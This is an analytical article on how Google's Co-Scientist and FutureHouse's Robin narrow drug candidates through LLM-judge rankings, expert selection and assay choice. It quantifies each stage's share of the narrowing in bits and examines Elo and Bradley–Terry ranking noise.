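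The published account of how drugs were selected for the leukaemia experiments begins with the shortlist of thirty. The oncologists chose five, favouring drugs that act on several processes at once, such as inflammation, altered metabolism and uncontrolled growth. They also considered how each drug might affect the cancer cells' surroundings and the cells' resistance to treatment. By the criterion of reasons, this is good evidence that the experts made the choice among the thirty. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin worked, while dimethyl fumarate failed, as did pravastatin, which belongs to the same class of cholesterol-lowering drugs as cerivastatin.

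Experts had a smaller role in a second run. The team directed Co-Scientist to rank drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, and gave it neither Dependency Map scores nor expert feedback. Experts then took the top three candidates from the list, on the criterion that no earlier data existed on treating the disease with them. That criterion concerns novelty, so the ranking seems to have mostly determined which drugs were considered promising.

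One of the three, KIRA6, inhibited the leukaemia cells, while nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect. Gottweis and colleagues report in *Nature* that KIRA6 reached half its full effect at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and at 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemic control cells, an encouraging 18-fold gap. But the drug required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar in two other leukaemia lines, both higher than the concentration for the control cells.

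The team also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In one leukaemia cell line, the drugs mostly reinforced each other. In another, they reinforced each other in some combinations and counteracted each other in others.

In the liver fibrosis work, experts selected three hypotheses from a list of fifteen, each with a full research proposal. Drugs aimed at two of the three targets reduced scarring activity without poisoning the cells. The figure of fifteen comes from the preprint. The main text of the *Nature* paper mentions only that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, so readers can't tell from it whether the experts chose among many or accepted whatever came first.

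### Robin ranked the test before the drugs

Robin needs less from the scientist at the start, only the name of a disease. In *ROBIN* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the disease was dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The software reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. For each mechanism, a literature-search agent wrote a report on an **assay**, a laboratory test that could show whether a drug helps. An LLM judge compared the reports in pairs, and Robin built the rest of the project on the winning report.

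The winning assay concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye that swallows and digests material shed by the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make the epithelium swallow more. The assay would track this with flow cytometry, which measures the fluorescence of individual cells.

Robin's published prompts show that the assay ranking shaped the drug search. A language model received the name of the winning assay and wrote the goal for the search from it, whereas in Co-Scientist a scientist writes the research goal. Robin then proposed thirty drugs, drawing on about 400 papers about the swallowing process and existing treatments. The prompt for each drug's report required a section on the drug's expected effect in the assay. The laboratory experiments used the same kind of assay.

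The choice of assay therefore determined what counted as success for every drug. If another of the ten assays had measured an inflammatory protein, a drug that reduces inflammation but leaves swallowing unchanged might have come first in it. With the assay it used, Robin would have had little reason to propose that drug, and the experiment would have recorded no effect even if a scientist had added it by hand.

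Robin took only the top-ranked of its ten assays forward and wrote thirty drug proposals for it. Doing the same for the other nine would have added up to 270 more, though some drugs would probably have appeared on several lists. A scientist who later read the thirty proposals could reject all of them, but to choose a different assay, and so a different measure of success, she would have to return to the ranking of assays.

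The judge's instructions were to prefer assays that are simple, quick to read and biologically relevant, and that measure a function directly. These preferences are sensible for a laboratory, but they could lead the judge to rank a mechanism that matters a great deal to patients below one that is easier to measure.

For the next ranking, domain experts compared pairs of drug proposals, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used their preferences to write the prompt for the judge that ranked the drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues describe no such step for the judge that ranked the assays, although that ranking affected every drug.

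Any drug search has to settle on some test, and this one had a scientific basis, since earlier studies had found that the swallowing process works less well in people with the disease. The scientists could have refused the assay, so by the criterion of formal authority they chose it. FutureHouse nevertheless credits Robin. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) says that Robin developed the experimental strategy.

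### From thirty drugs to ripasudil

An LLM judge ranked the thirty drugs, and the team tested the top five: exendin-4, fingolimod, MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. Robin's design lets scientists review the ranked list, so the team could still have considered lower-ranked drugs. In practice, the team decided how many drugs to test, and the ranking determined which ones.

Robin's published prompt for proposing drugs requires single agents and rules out combinations, yet a combination reached the top five. This is a good reason to check prompts against what happened. The experiments used an earlier version of Robin, which Ghareeb and colleagues later turned into a fixed sequence of steps. The prompt may have changed in between, or the model may have ignored the instruction. Only a log of the original run could show which.

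The scientists did change the assay themselves. Robin had suggested giving the cells fluorescently labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, the material they swallow in the eye. The team instead used pHrodo beads, which were available and light up in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it swallows. This also changed the standard for every drug, though much less than the choice of assay had. For example, a drug that helps cells recognise the natural fragments might not help them take up beads.

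The team also chose doses from the literature. When it found several suitable concentrations, it used the highest, so a drug that works best at a lower dose could have looked ineffective. Both decisions could affect which candidates succeeded, even though neither removed one from a list, so they belong in the funnel as human-controlled steps.

Y-27632 became the lead candidate from the first five. It increased swallowing in the assay and blocks rho kinase, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity and used the first results to write a second list of drugs. The team tested ten of them, but the preprint doesn't give the length of the list or the reason for choosing those ten. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase inhibitor, already approved in Japan to treat glaucoma.

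Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil raised swallowing to 7.5 times the level in the control cells. A human scientist who analysed the data from the same round found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysis needs its own row because its results can differ this much and they shape which drugs Robin proposes next.

The first cut-off probably also affected the second round. Robin's case for ripasudil drew on the results from Y-27632. If Y-27632 had ranked sixth, the team would not have tested it in the first round, and the second list might have been quite different.

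The preprint also doesn't fully account for what the team tested. Its table of drug concentrations lists 21 substances, but the two rounds described in the text cover at most 16. Some of the others may have been controls. Anyone tracing how candidates were dropped would need to find out how these substances came to be tested, since a scientist may have added them.

The later *Nature* version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), adds that KL001 also worked in laboratory tests on cells. The preprint's experiments used ARPE-19, a standard laboratory cell line. Ghareeb (2026) says in *Robin* that the published study included validation in primary human retinal pigment cells, which come directly from human tissue.

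### The two funnels

Outsiders can inspect how Robin filters candidates more easily than how Co-Scientist does, because FutureHouse has released Robin's code and, according to the preprint, sample records of its runs will be available. In the table, "unclear" means the published descriptions do not establish whether a scientist can view the rejected candidates.

| System | Step | What can happen to a candidate | Who controls the step | Can anyone see the rejects later? |
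|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Turning the goal into criteria | The system may never write it | The scientist writes the goal; the model interprets it | No, because they do not exist |
| Co-Scientist | Safety classifiers (May 2026) | The system may never write it, or may withhold it | Google | Unclear |
| Co-Scientist | Initial review, without web search | Removal | The model, under default and custom criteria | Unclear |
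| Co-Scientist | Full review and deeper checks | Removal, or repair at a later step | The model, under the same criteria | Unclear |
| Co-Scientist | Grouping of similar hypotheses | Merging with a near-duplicate | The model | Unclear |
| Co-Scientist | Tournament | Demotion | The LLM judge; scientists can add reviews | Yes, as far down as the scientist's ranked list goes |
| Co-Scientist | Rewriting of top hypotheses | A new version may overtake the original | The model | The system keeps the originals |
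| Co-Scientist | Research overview | Omission from the summary | The model | Yes, if they appear in the ranked list |
| Co-Scientist | Score thresholds (wider drug search) | Removal | The research team sets them; a calculation applies them | Not by the public |
| Co-Scientist | Pre-screening before expert rating | Removal | An oncologist | The preprint gives the criteria and one example |
| Co-Scientist | Final selection | Not chosen for testing | Expert scientists | Yes, by the experts who chose |
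| Robin | Proposing ten mechanisms and assays | Drugs for other mechanisms may never appear | The model, from the name of the disease | No, because they do not exist |
| Robin | Ranking the assays | Nine assays drop out, and with them the drugs they would have led to | The LLM judge; scientists can refuse the result | The assays, from the records of a run; the unwritten drugs, no |
| Robin | Writing the drug goal and proposing thirty drugs | The system may never write it | The model | No, because they do not exist |
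| Robin | Ranking the drugs | Demotion | The LLM judge, with a prompt based on expert comparisons | Yes, in the ranked list |
| Robin | Final selection, first round | Not chosen for testing | Scientists, who followed the ranking | Yes, in the ranked list |
| Robin | Choosing beads and doses | A drug may look better or worse | Scientists | The preprint reports both decisions |
| Robin | Analysing results and writing a second list | A line of work may gain or lose priority | The analysis agent and the model; a scientist also analysed the data | The preprint includes both analyses |
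| Robin | Final selection, second round | Not chosen for testing | Scientists | The preprint does not list the drugs they passed over |

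## Calculating how much narrowing each stage does

The counts in a funnel let us compare how much each stage narrowed the field. Counting removals exaggerates the role of early stages, because they have more candidates to remove. In the yeast example, the ranking stage removed almost fourteen times as many candidates as the biologist did, but it kept one in twelve and she kept one in five, so their cuts were much closer in proportion.

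### Narrowing in bits

A fairer measure is the number of times a stage halves the list of candidates, counted in **bits**. A stage that reduces N candidates to k contributes log₂(N/k) bits. Going from 40 candidates to 20 is one bit, as is going from 4 to 2.

Bits are convenient because splitting a stage into smaller steps does not change the total. If one step goes from N to k and the next from k to m, then log₂(N/k) + log₂(k/m) = log₂(N/m). In the yeast example, the automated review (120 to 80 candidates) contributes 0.6 bits, merging near-duplicates (80 to 60) 0.4, and the cut to a top ten 2.6, for a ranking total of 3.6 bits. The biologist's choice of two from ten adds 2.3 bits, so she did about 40 percent of the narrowing from 120 to two.

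In Co-Scientist's leukaemia search, cutting the 2,300 permitted drugs to the oncologists' shortlist of thirty is about 6.3 bits of narrowing, and cutting those thirty to the five the oncologists chose is about 2.6 bits. By this measure, the software did roughly 70 percent of the narrowing.

This calculation is only illustrative, because Gottweis and colleagues describe the 2,300 drugs as the list that Co-Scientist was to explore across many types of cancer, and do not show that it scored every drug for leukaemia. If it wrote leukaemia proposals for only 200 of them, ranking those 200 would account for 2.7 bits, and the other 3.5 would come from whatever led the system to write about those drugs. The oncologists' 2.6 bits would stay the same, because the paper reports both numbers used to calculate them.

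Robin's first round also went from thirty drugs to five, which is 2.6 bits. But the team tested the judge's top five, so the scientists' own narrowing was log₂(5/5), or zero bits. The software's earlier choice of one assay from ten adds another 3.3 bits to its share, if each of the other assays would have led to thirty different drugs.

A zero does not prove that the scientists deferred to the ranking. If they had read all thirty reports and independently preferred the same five drugs, the counts would be identical. The calculation assumes that the scientists considered only the shortlist, but the counts do not show whether they did.

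### Why bits do not measure influence on quality

A judge that ranked candidates at random would contribute as many bits as an excellent one, because bits measure only how much a stage narrows the pool, whatever the quality of the candidates it keeps. Suppose a pool has 1,000 candidates whose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Quality here means whatever the scientist cares about, measured in standard deviations from the pool's average. An LLM judge ranks the pool, and a scientist reads the top ten and picks one. The ranking stage contributes log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and the scientist contributes log₂(10), or 3.3 bits.

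Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, where 0 would be a random order and 1 a perfect one. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021), which analyses how often noisy selection catches a top candidate, relates this correlation to the size of the judge's errors. If a score is quality plus random error, and the error's spread is ξ times that of quality, the correlation is 1/√(1 + ξ²). The errors are therefore about 3.2 times as spread out as quality at a correlation of 0.3, and about 1.3 times at 0.6.

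The average quality of the shortlist is the correlation multiplied by the shortlist's average score. The ten highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the shortlist's average quality is 0.3 × 2.65, or about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

The scientist's own judgement has a correlation of 0.6 with quality across the whole pool, and her errors are unrelated to the judge's. Her contribution takes three steps to work out:

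1. Quality varies a little less within the shortlist than in the whole pool. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.92 instead of 1, because the ten candidates all have similar scores from the judge.
2. The variance of her own assessments within the list is 0.6² × 0.92 + 0.8² = 0.97. A candidate that she rates one standard deviation above the others is therefore better by 0.6 × 0.92 / √0.97, or about 0.56.
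3. The highest of ten normally distributed assessments is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so her pick beats the shortlist's average by 0.56 × 1.54, or about 0.86.

Her pick therefore averages about 1.65. The ranking stage did twice as much narrowing as she did, but she raised the quality slightly more.

The scientist's contribution depends only weakly on the assumption that her errors are independent of the judge's. If the two thought alike enough that their assessments correlated at 0.5, she would still add about 0.81. Her contribution depends more on how good the judge is. The table varies the ranking's correlation with quality and keeps the scientist's at 0.6.

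| Correlation of ranking with quality | Average quality of the top ten | Added by the scientist | Average quality of her pick | Chance that the best of the 1,000 is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random order) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.65 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 2.25 | 32% |

The number of bits is the same in every row. When the judge is better, the result is better but the scientist contributes less to it, partly because the shortlisted candidates differ less in quality.

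The table can also be used to apply the criterion of counterfactual dependence. At a correlation of 0.3, replacing the judge with a random order would lower the quality of the final pick by about 0.73, while replacing the scientist with a random draw from the shortlist would lower it by 0.86. The correlations are invented, and with a stronger judge or a less expert scientist, replacing the judge could easily cause the larger drop, so anyone applying this to a real system has to measure them.

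Average quality can also mislead when the cut-off is a score rather than a rank. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that noise then both weakens the link between score and quality and changes how many candidates pass. If an error-free judge would pass more than about 80 percent of candidates, some noise can raise the average quality of those that pass. Suppose 95 percent of a pool deserves to pass a review. An error-free review would pass exactly those candidates, and their quality would average 0.11 standard deviations above the pool's mean. If the review instead makes random errors about 1.7 times as spread out as quality, only 80 percent pass, and their average rises to 0.18. The noisy review narrows the pool more, and the candidates it passes are better on average, but about one in six of all candidates is a good one that it wrongly rejects.

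This matters for lenient early reviews, which may remove only a few candidates. It does not happen with a fixed top ten, where more noise always lowers the average.

### What the scientist cannot recover

Another way to assess a ranking is to check how often the best candidate stays on the shortlist. One objective in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) is to choose the set of k options most likely to contain the best one.

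The best of 1,000 normally distributed candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in quality. If the ranking's correlation with quality is 0.3, this candidate's expected score is 0.3 × 3.24, or 0.97, but it needs about 2.33 to reach the top ten. Scores vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95. The best candidate needs a favourable error of at least (2.33 − 0.97)/0.95, or about 1.43 standard deviations, which happens about 8 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.6, its expected score is 1.94 and the standard deviation of the errors is 0.8, so it needs a favourable error of only 0.48 standard deviations and reaches the top ten about 32 percent of the time.

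Lengthening the shortlist raises the chance of including the best candidate, but slowly. At a correlation of 0.3, the scientist would need to read about 165 candidates to have an even chance of seeing the best one, compared with about 26 at 0.6.

Even if the scientist read all 1,000 candidates with equal care, she would pick the best one only 7 or 8 percent of the time, because her own judgement is imperfect. With the weaker judge's shortlist, her chance is about 4 percent, since she picks the best candidate roughly half the time when it is on the list. The expected quality of her pick better shows how much she loses by using the shortlist. Reading everything would raise it from 1.65 to 1.94, a modest gain for a hundred times as much reading.

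Many laboratories would be happy with any of several excellent ideas, and *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* gives a formula for this case. If c is the probability that a given candidate belongs to the best 1 percent and passes the cut-off, the chance that at least one such candidate in a pool of n passes is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. For the pool of 1,000, with a score cut-off that passes ten candidates on average, this chance is about 43 percent at a correlation of 0.3 and 85 percent at 0.6. The same analysis shows that in very large pools, passing a fixed number of candidates does strictly better than using a score cut-off that passes that number on average.

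So a weak ranking will probably lose the best idea, but it has a reasonable chance of keeping a very good one. How much that loss matters depends on the field. Missing one drug may not matter much if several would each slow the disease. But if the biologist wants to know why her yeast stops dividing and only one candidate is right, the ranking needs to keep that candidate.

### Where the calculation breaks down

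The size of the starting pool is the hardest number to settle. The leukaemia calculation began with 2,300 drugs, but Co-Scientist's wider search covered 75,900 pairs of drugs and cancers. Counting from those pairs to the same thirty leukaemia ideas gives 11.3 bits instead of 6.3. The extra five bits come from the researchers' decision to restrict the search to one disease. Small errors in the pool's size matter much less. Gottweis and colleagues give the number of cancer types as 33 in the preprint and 34 in *Nature*, a difference of 0.04 bits.

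The size of the pool can also be an arbitrary setting. Robin prompts the model to generate an exact number of drug proposals, and the user can change that number. Asking for sixty instead of thirty would add one bit to the ranking stage's share, even if the extra thirty were hopeless and the final five stayed the same.

Near-duplicates also inflate N. Ghareeb and colleagues list ten drugs that Robin proposed for each of ten other diseases. The list for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited disease of the nervous system, includes both elamipretide and SS-31, two names for the same compound. Both names also appear in the list for sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age. Five of the ten drugs for glaucoma (netarsudil, Y-27632, ripasudil, fasudil and KD025) are different drugs that all block rho kinase, so that list contains at most six mechanisms to test.

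Whether to merge such candidates depends on the decision. A chemist choosing between rho kinase inhibitors needs to see them separately, while a biologist choosing between mechanisms does not. The count should use the same unit throughout. In the yeast example, merging twenty repeats removed no ideas, so it should contribute no bits. If the pool contained no other repeats, it held 100 distinct ideas, and the ranking stage contributed 3.3 bits instead of 3.6.

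Rewriting causes a different problem because it adds candidates during the run. A step that turns ten hypotheses into twenty counts as −1 bit under the formula, however much it improves them. Gottweis and colleagues contrast Co-Scientist's repeated refinement with brute-force generation, and much of what the system contributes may come from this refinement, which the calculation in bits doesn't measure.

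The research goal narrows the field before the candidates are counted. If a goal without the yeast biologist's two-month limit would have produced 1,000 candidates, of which 120 met the limit, then setting it contributed about 3.1 bits. Together with her final selection, that would give her 5.4 bits against the software's 3.6. Nobody knows how many candidates there would really have been without the limit, and the model may also have left out ideas that her goal allowed, which would add to the software's share of the narrowing. The bit calculation therefore measures only how much each stage narrowed the existing pool, not the whole space of possible hypotheses.

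### The counts a paper should report

A basic calculation needs three numbers: how many candidates the system ranked, how many the scientists considered, and how many they chose. Accounting for duplicates, reviews and human additions takes a few more. In the table, "not given" means that the number doesn't appear in the main text of the *Nature* paper for Co-Scientist, or in the preprint for Robin.

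| Count | Co-Scientist, first leukaemia run | Robin, first round | Robin, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates generated, with rewritten versions counted separately | Not given; the list of permitted drugs had 2,300 entries | 30 drugs, after 10 assays | Not given |
| Distinct candidates after merging duplicates | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Candidates entering and leaving each automated review | Not given | No separate removal step described | No separate removal step described |
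| Candidates ranked | Not given | 30 | Not given |
| Candidates available to the scientists | 30 | 30, in the ranked list | Not given |
| Candidates the scientists actually read | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Candidates added by scientists | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Candidates chosen for testing | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Runs attempted before the reported one | Not given | Not given | Not given |

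The number of candidates scientists read and the number of runs are both easy to overlook. Scientists can read far fewer candidates than are available to them, and the difference determines whether Robin's first round left the team zero bits of narrowing or up to 2.6. Choosing between runs is also narrowing. If a team tries five versions of a goal and continues with the most promising output, that choice adds 2.3 bits of narrowing that do not appear in the funnel of the run they kept.

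If Robin again proposed thirty drugs in its second round, narrowing them to ten amounted to 1.6 bits. Because of the missing counts, we can't tell how much of that narrowing came from the ranking and how much from the scientists.

At least some of the missing numbers for Co-Scientist should be easy to recover. Its supervisor agent periodically counts how many hypotheses the system has generated and how many still need review, and stores these counts in the system's memory. If the developers kept those records, they could report the size of the pool without running the search again.

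## How pairwise comparisons produce a ranking and a cut-off

In Co-Scientist and Robin, whether a candidate lands above or below the cut-off depends on a long series of pairwise comparisons and the arithmetic that turns them into a ranked list. The counts in a funnel show only how many candidates the ranking stage removes.

Each comparison is a prompt to an LLM judge. In an example from Gottweis and colleagues for Co-Scientist, the prompt contains the research goal, the criteria, two hypotheses and a review of each. The judge must briefly explain which hypothesis is better and end with its number, so it cannot declare a draw. It must also ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, because scores from different reviews may not be comparable. A second prompt, for longer comparisons, adds that only one of the two hypotheses can be implemented, so the judge has to consider which is more worth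 pursuing and not only which is more likely to be true.

### Elo ratings change after every match

Co-Scientist turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, and Google DeepMind still described its tournament as Elo-based in May 2026. The method comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. Every candidate has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If candidates A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is:

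E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Without draws, the expected score is the probability of winning. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and E_A is 1/1.56, or 64 percent. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and 400 gives 91 percent.

After the match, the rating of A changes to:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is the update size, which limits how far one match can move a rating.

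Co-Scientist starts every new hypothesis at a rating of 1200. Suppose the yeast biologist's protein idea meets the leaky-membrane idea in the first match for both, and assume an update size of 32, a common value in chess. Each has an expected score of 0.5. If the protein idea wins, it gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1216, while the membrane idea drops to 1184. Ratings change less when the result is expected. If the protein idea had started the match at 1300, a win would have added only 11.5 points, and a loss would have taken away 20.5.

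If the two ideas are compared again and the membrane idea wins, the protein idea, whose expected score was 0.546, loses 17.5 points and drops to 1198.5. The membrane idea rises to 1201.5. Each has now won once, and the membrane idea ranks higher only because its win came second.

This suits chess, where players improve and decline. With an update size of 32 and evenly matched opponents, the effect of a result on a rating halves about every fifteen matches, so the rating mostly reflects recent results. By contrast, Co-Scientist leaves a hypothesis unchanged once it is written, so there is little reason to give its latest match more weight than its first, although the reviews that the judge reads may have improved in between. With a fixed update size, a rating also never fully settles. At 32, it fluctuates around its long-run value with a standard deviation of about 50 points, however many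 matches the hypothesis plays. A smaller update size would make the ratings steadier, but good hypotheses would take longer to rise.

### The Bradley–Terry model uses all the results at once

Robin uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each candidate a positive number p, its strength, and the probability that candidate i beats candidate j is:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

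If a rating is defined as 400 × log₁₀(p), this formula gives the same predictions as Elo's. Elo adjusts two ratings after each match, whereas a Bradley–Terry calculation uses all the results together to find the strengths that would have made them most probable. With those strengths, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The order of the matches has no effect, so the protein and membrane ideas, with one win each, would get the same strength.

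The model can also rank candidates that were never compared with each other. Suppose the protein idea beat a third hypothesis in three comparisons out of four, and that hypothesis beat the membrane idea in three out of four. The protein idea is then three times as strong as the third hypothesis and nine times as strong as the membrane idea, so it should beat the membrane idea 90 percent of the time.

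That inference assumes that the judge's preferences lie along a single scale, and they may not. A judge could prefer A to B because it is more novel, B to C because it is easier to test, and C to A because it is more plausible. Given only these three comparisons, the model would assign A, B and C the same strength, and no ordering would match all three preferences. Elo makes the same assumption. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations but consider it a good proxy for relative ranking.

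Forcing the judge to pick a winner also hides near-ties, because a single comparison between two equally good candidates then looks just like one between a good candidate and a bad one. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 language models form hypotheses from incomplete evidence. Their judge could choose among five verdicts, including a tie, and they used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties.

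### Which candidates meet, and how often

The sixty yeast candidates that survived review make 1,770 possible pairs. Debating every pair would take a lot of computing, so Co-Scientist schedules matches selectively. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and top-ranked ones. The judge compares top-ranked hypotheses through a simulated debate among experts, typically of three to five turns and at most ten. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single-turn comparison.

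Matching similar hypotheses makes sense, because two versions of the protein idea are easier to compare than a protein and a membrane. But an Elo match only moves points from the loser to the winner. If ten membrane hypotheses were compared only with each other, their average rating would stay at 1200, whether they were the ten best in the pool or the ten worst. Co-Scientist does not isolate groups like this, but the fewer matches it schedules between groups, the longer a strong group can stay underrated.

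Giving top-ranked hypotheses more matches directs computing to the part of the list that the scientist will see. The extra matches also tend to bring overrated hypotheses down, but underrated ones get fewer chances to recover. A hypothesis that would win 60 percent of its matches against typical opponents has a 16 percent chance of losing its first two, which would leave it with a rating of about 1169. The priority for new hypotheses gives it some protection, but only while it is new.

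LLM judges can favour whichever candidate comes first (or second) in the prompt, and Gottweis and colleagues say that the multi-turn debates also reduce this bias. Hypotheses near the bottom get only single-turn comparisons, which lack this protection but determine whether a hypothesis rises far enough to be debated. Zhong and colleagues addressed the bias more directly by running every comparison twice, with the positions swapped, and averaging the two verdicts.

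### Early winners shape later candidates

An early match can affect later hypotheses because Co-Scientist rewrites its top-ranked hypotheses and feeds recurring criticisms back into its prompts. The agent that writes new hypotheses also receives an overview based on the top-ranked ones.

Suppose the protein idea and the leaky membrane idea are equally promising, but the protein idea is near the top after a few matches by luck. The system then writes five new versions of the protein idea and none of the membrane idea. If the quality of every version follows the same bell curve, the best of the six protein versions will be, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, while the expected quality of the single membrane version is just the mean. The judge may then correctly rank a protein version first.

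The protein idea took the lead by luck, but further development made it the stronger idea. A biologist who checked the final ranking against her own judgement might find nothing wrong with it. She would have to look at the history of the run to discover that the membrane idea never got the same development. By the criterion of counterfactual dependence, a few early verdicts may have influenced her experiments more than any of the judge's later decisions.

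Co-Scientist has safeguards that should preserve some variety, but they don't give the membrane idea the five attempts it missed. A new version of a hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200, whatever its parent's rating, and has to win its own matches. One rewriting strategy moves away from existing hypotheses, and the agent that writes new ones uses the criticisms selectively to avoid fitting them too closely.

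Robin's drug ranking has no such loop within a round because the judge ranks a fixed list. The ranking's main weakness is the number of comparisons.

### Fifth and sixth place

Ghareeb and colleagues had the judge compare every pair when there were 25 or fewer candidates, and 300 randomly selected pairs when there were more. Robin's thirty drugs make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, so the judge would have compared about two-thirds of them. Each comparison involves two drugs, so each drug would have been in 600/30 = 20 comparisons on average, and nearly always between 15 and 25. Any two drugs had a 31 percent chance of not being compared with each other.

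Suppose the drug in fifth place won 14 of its 20 comparisons, or 70 percent, and the drug in sixth won 12, or 60 percent. The standard error of a win rate, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the fifth drug this is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or 10.2 percentage points, and for the sixth it is 11.0. The gap between the two win rates is 10 points, and its standard error is about 15. If 70 and 60 percent were the drugs' true win rates, the weaker drug would still finish ahead about a quarter of the time. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of the opponents each drug happened to meet, but it can't remove this random variation.

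A ten-point gap is also generous. If the true win rates of thirty drugs followed a bell curve around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the fifth-best drug would average about 71 percent and the sixth-best about 68. The best and second-best would average almost nine points apart. Win rates are closer together around fifth place than at the top, so a cut-off there has to separate drugs that are hard to tell apart.

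These standard errors are calculated as if every verdict were a new random draw, so they overstate how much a second run would differ. When Ghareeb and colleagues gave the judge the same comparison again, it picked the same drug 88 percent of the time. If we account for this, and for each drug being compared with about 20 of the 29 others, the chance that the 60 percent drug finishes ahead of the 70 percent drug falls to roughly one in six. For drugs at 71 and 68 percent, the chance that the lower one finishes ahead is still about 40 percent.

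The team tested the top five drugs, so the fifth got an experiment and the sixth did not. If the two were this close, their order may have depended on which 300 pairs the software happened to draw. Under the criterion of reasons, neither the scientists' standards nor the judge's would then explain why only one of them was tested. The scientists could have examined both drugs and chosen between them, but they could not have known from the ranked list alone that this choice needed a closer look.

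More comparisons would help, but each drug would need about 180 comparisons, or 2,700 in total, for a gap between 70 and 60 percent to equal two standard errors. That is nine times as many as Robin used. There are only 435 distinct pairs, so the judge would have to assess each one about six times, and a judge that usually gives the same answer adds less information with each repeat. Longer lists make the problem worse because the sample stays at 300 comparisons. Sixty drugs would get only ten each.

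Robin's ten assays made only 45 pairs, so the judge could compare them all. Random sampling of pairs therefore didn't affect the ranking, but each assay's rank depended on just nine comparisons, and the top-ranked assay shaped the whole drug search.

Even with far more comparisons, the order of closely ranked entrants can depend on how the ranking is calculated. Zhong and colleagues used 988 cases and ranked entrants by their average rating across six fields. The entrants in fourth, fifth and sixth place won 57.8, 58.2 and 59.1 percent of their comparisons, so ranking them by win rate would have reversed their order.

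### What a rating measures

A rating is a candidate's relative standing in one pool, under one judge and one set of criteria. Adding 500 points to every candidate's rating would not change any prediction, so the number means nothing by itself. If a yeast hypothesis and a leukaemia hypothesis are both rated 1400 in their own pools, that does not show they are equally good. If all sixty yeast candidates were poor, the least poor would still come first, perhaps with a high rating.

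Absolute scores could in principle reveal that a whole pool of candidates is poor, so Zhong and colleagues also had their judge score each answer from 1 to 5. But the models' scores fell within less than one point of each other, which made the models harder to tell apart. LLM judges also often score outputs higher than people do, according to the review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*. Pairwise comparison avoids part of this problem because a judge that overrates everything equally will still pick the better of two candidates.

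Pairwise comparison doesn't avoid a bias towards particular features. Suppose a judge's preference for hypotheses that name a specific molecule is worth 100 rating points. Of two otherwise equal hypotheses, the one that names a molecule will win 64 percent of the time. Luck may hide this advantage after ten comparisons, but after a thousand independent ones that hypothesis will almost certainly rank higher. More comparisons reduce the noise but not the bias, so the ranking reflects the judge's preferences more precisely.

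Consistency also doesn't show that a judge chooses well. Robin's judge was more consistent than the human experts, who repeated their own verdicts only 61 percent of the time, but a judge that always chose the longer report would be perfectly consistent.

### Why a rising rating is weak evidence

Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses from each of Co-Scientist's runs on 203 research goals into ten equal batches, from earliest to latest. On average across the goals, both the best rating in a batch and the mean of its top ten ratings rose over time. For 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts, the researchers also entered the experts' own best guesses and answers from other AI models into the comparisons. Co-Scientist's hypotheses came to be rated higher than both, and their ratings showed no sign of levelling off. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings come from the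 system's own judge, which may favour qualities that do not match accuracy or scientists' preferences.

A hypothesis's rating can rise without the hypothesis changing. With an update size of 32, a hypothesis rated 1400 rises to about 1467 after beating ten newcomers in a row, each rated 1200. The highest rating in a pool also tends to rise as the pool grows, because more candidates mean more chances of an unusually high rating. Comparing batches of equal size guards against this second effect.

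Higher ratings for later batches suggest that the judge favours the later hypotheses, but they cannot show whether those hypotheses are more likely to survive an experiment. In Co-Scientist, the same model writes and judges the hypotheses, the prompts for both jobs include the same criteria, and the writing agents receive summaries of the criticisms made in the judge's debates, so later hypotheses should suit the judge better either way. Robin separates the roles to some extent, since OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them, but two models can favour the same kinds of hypotheses.

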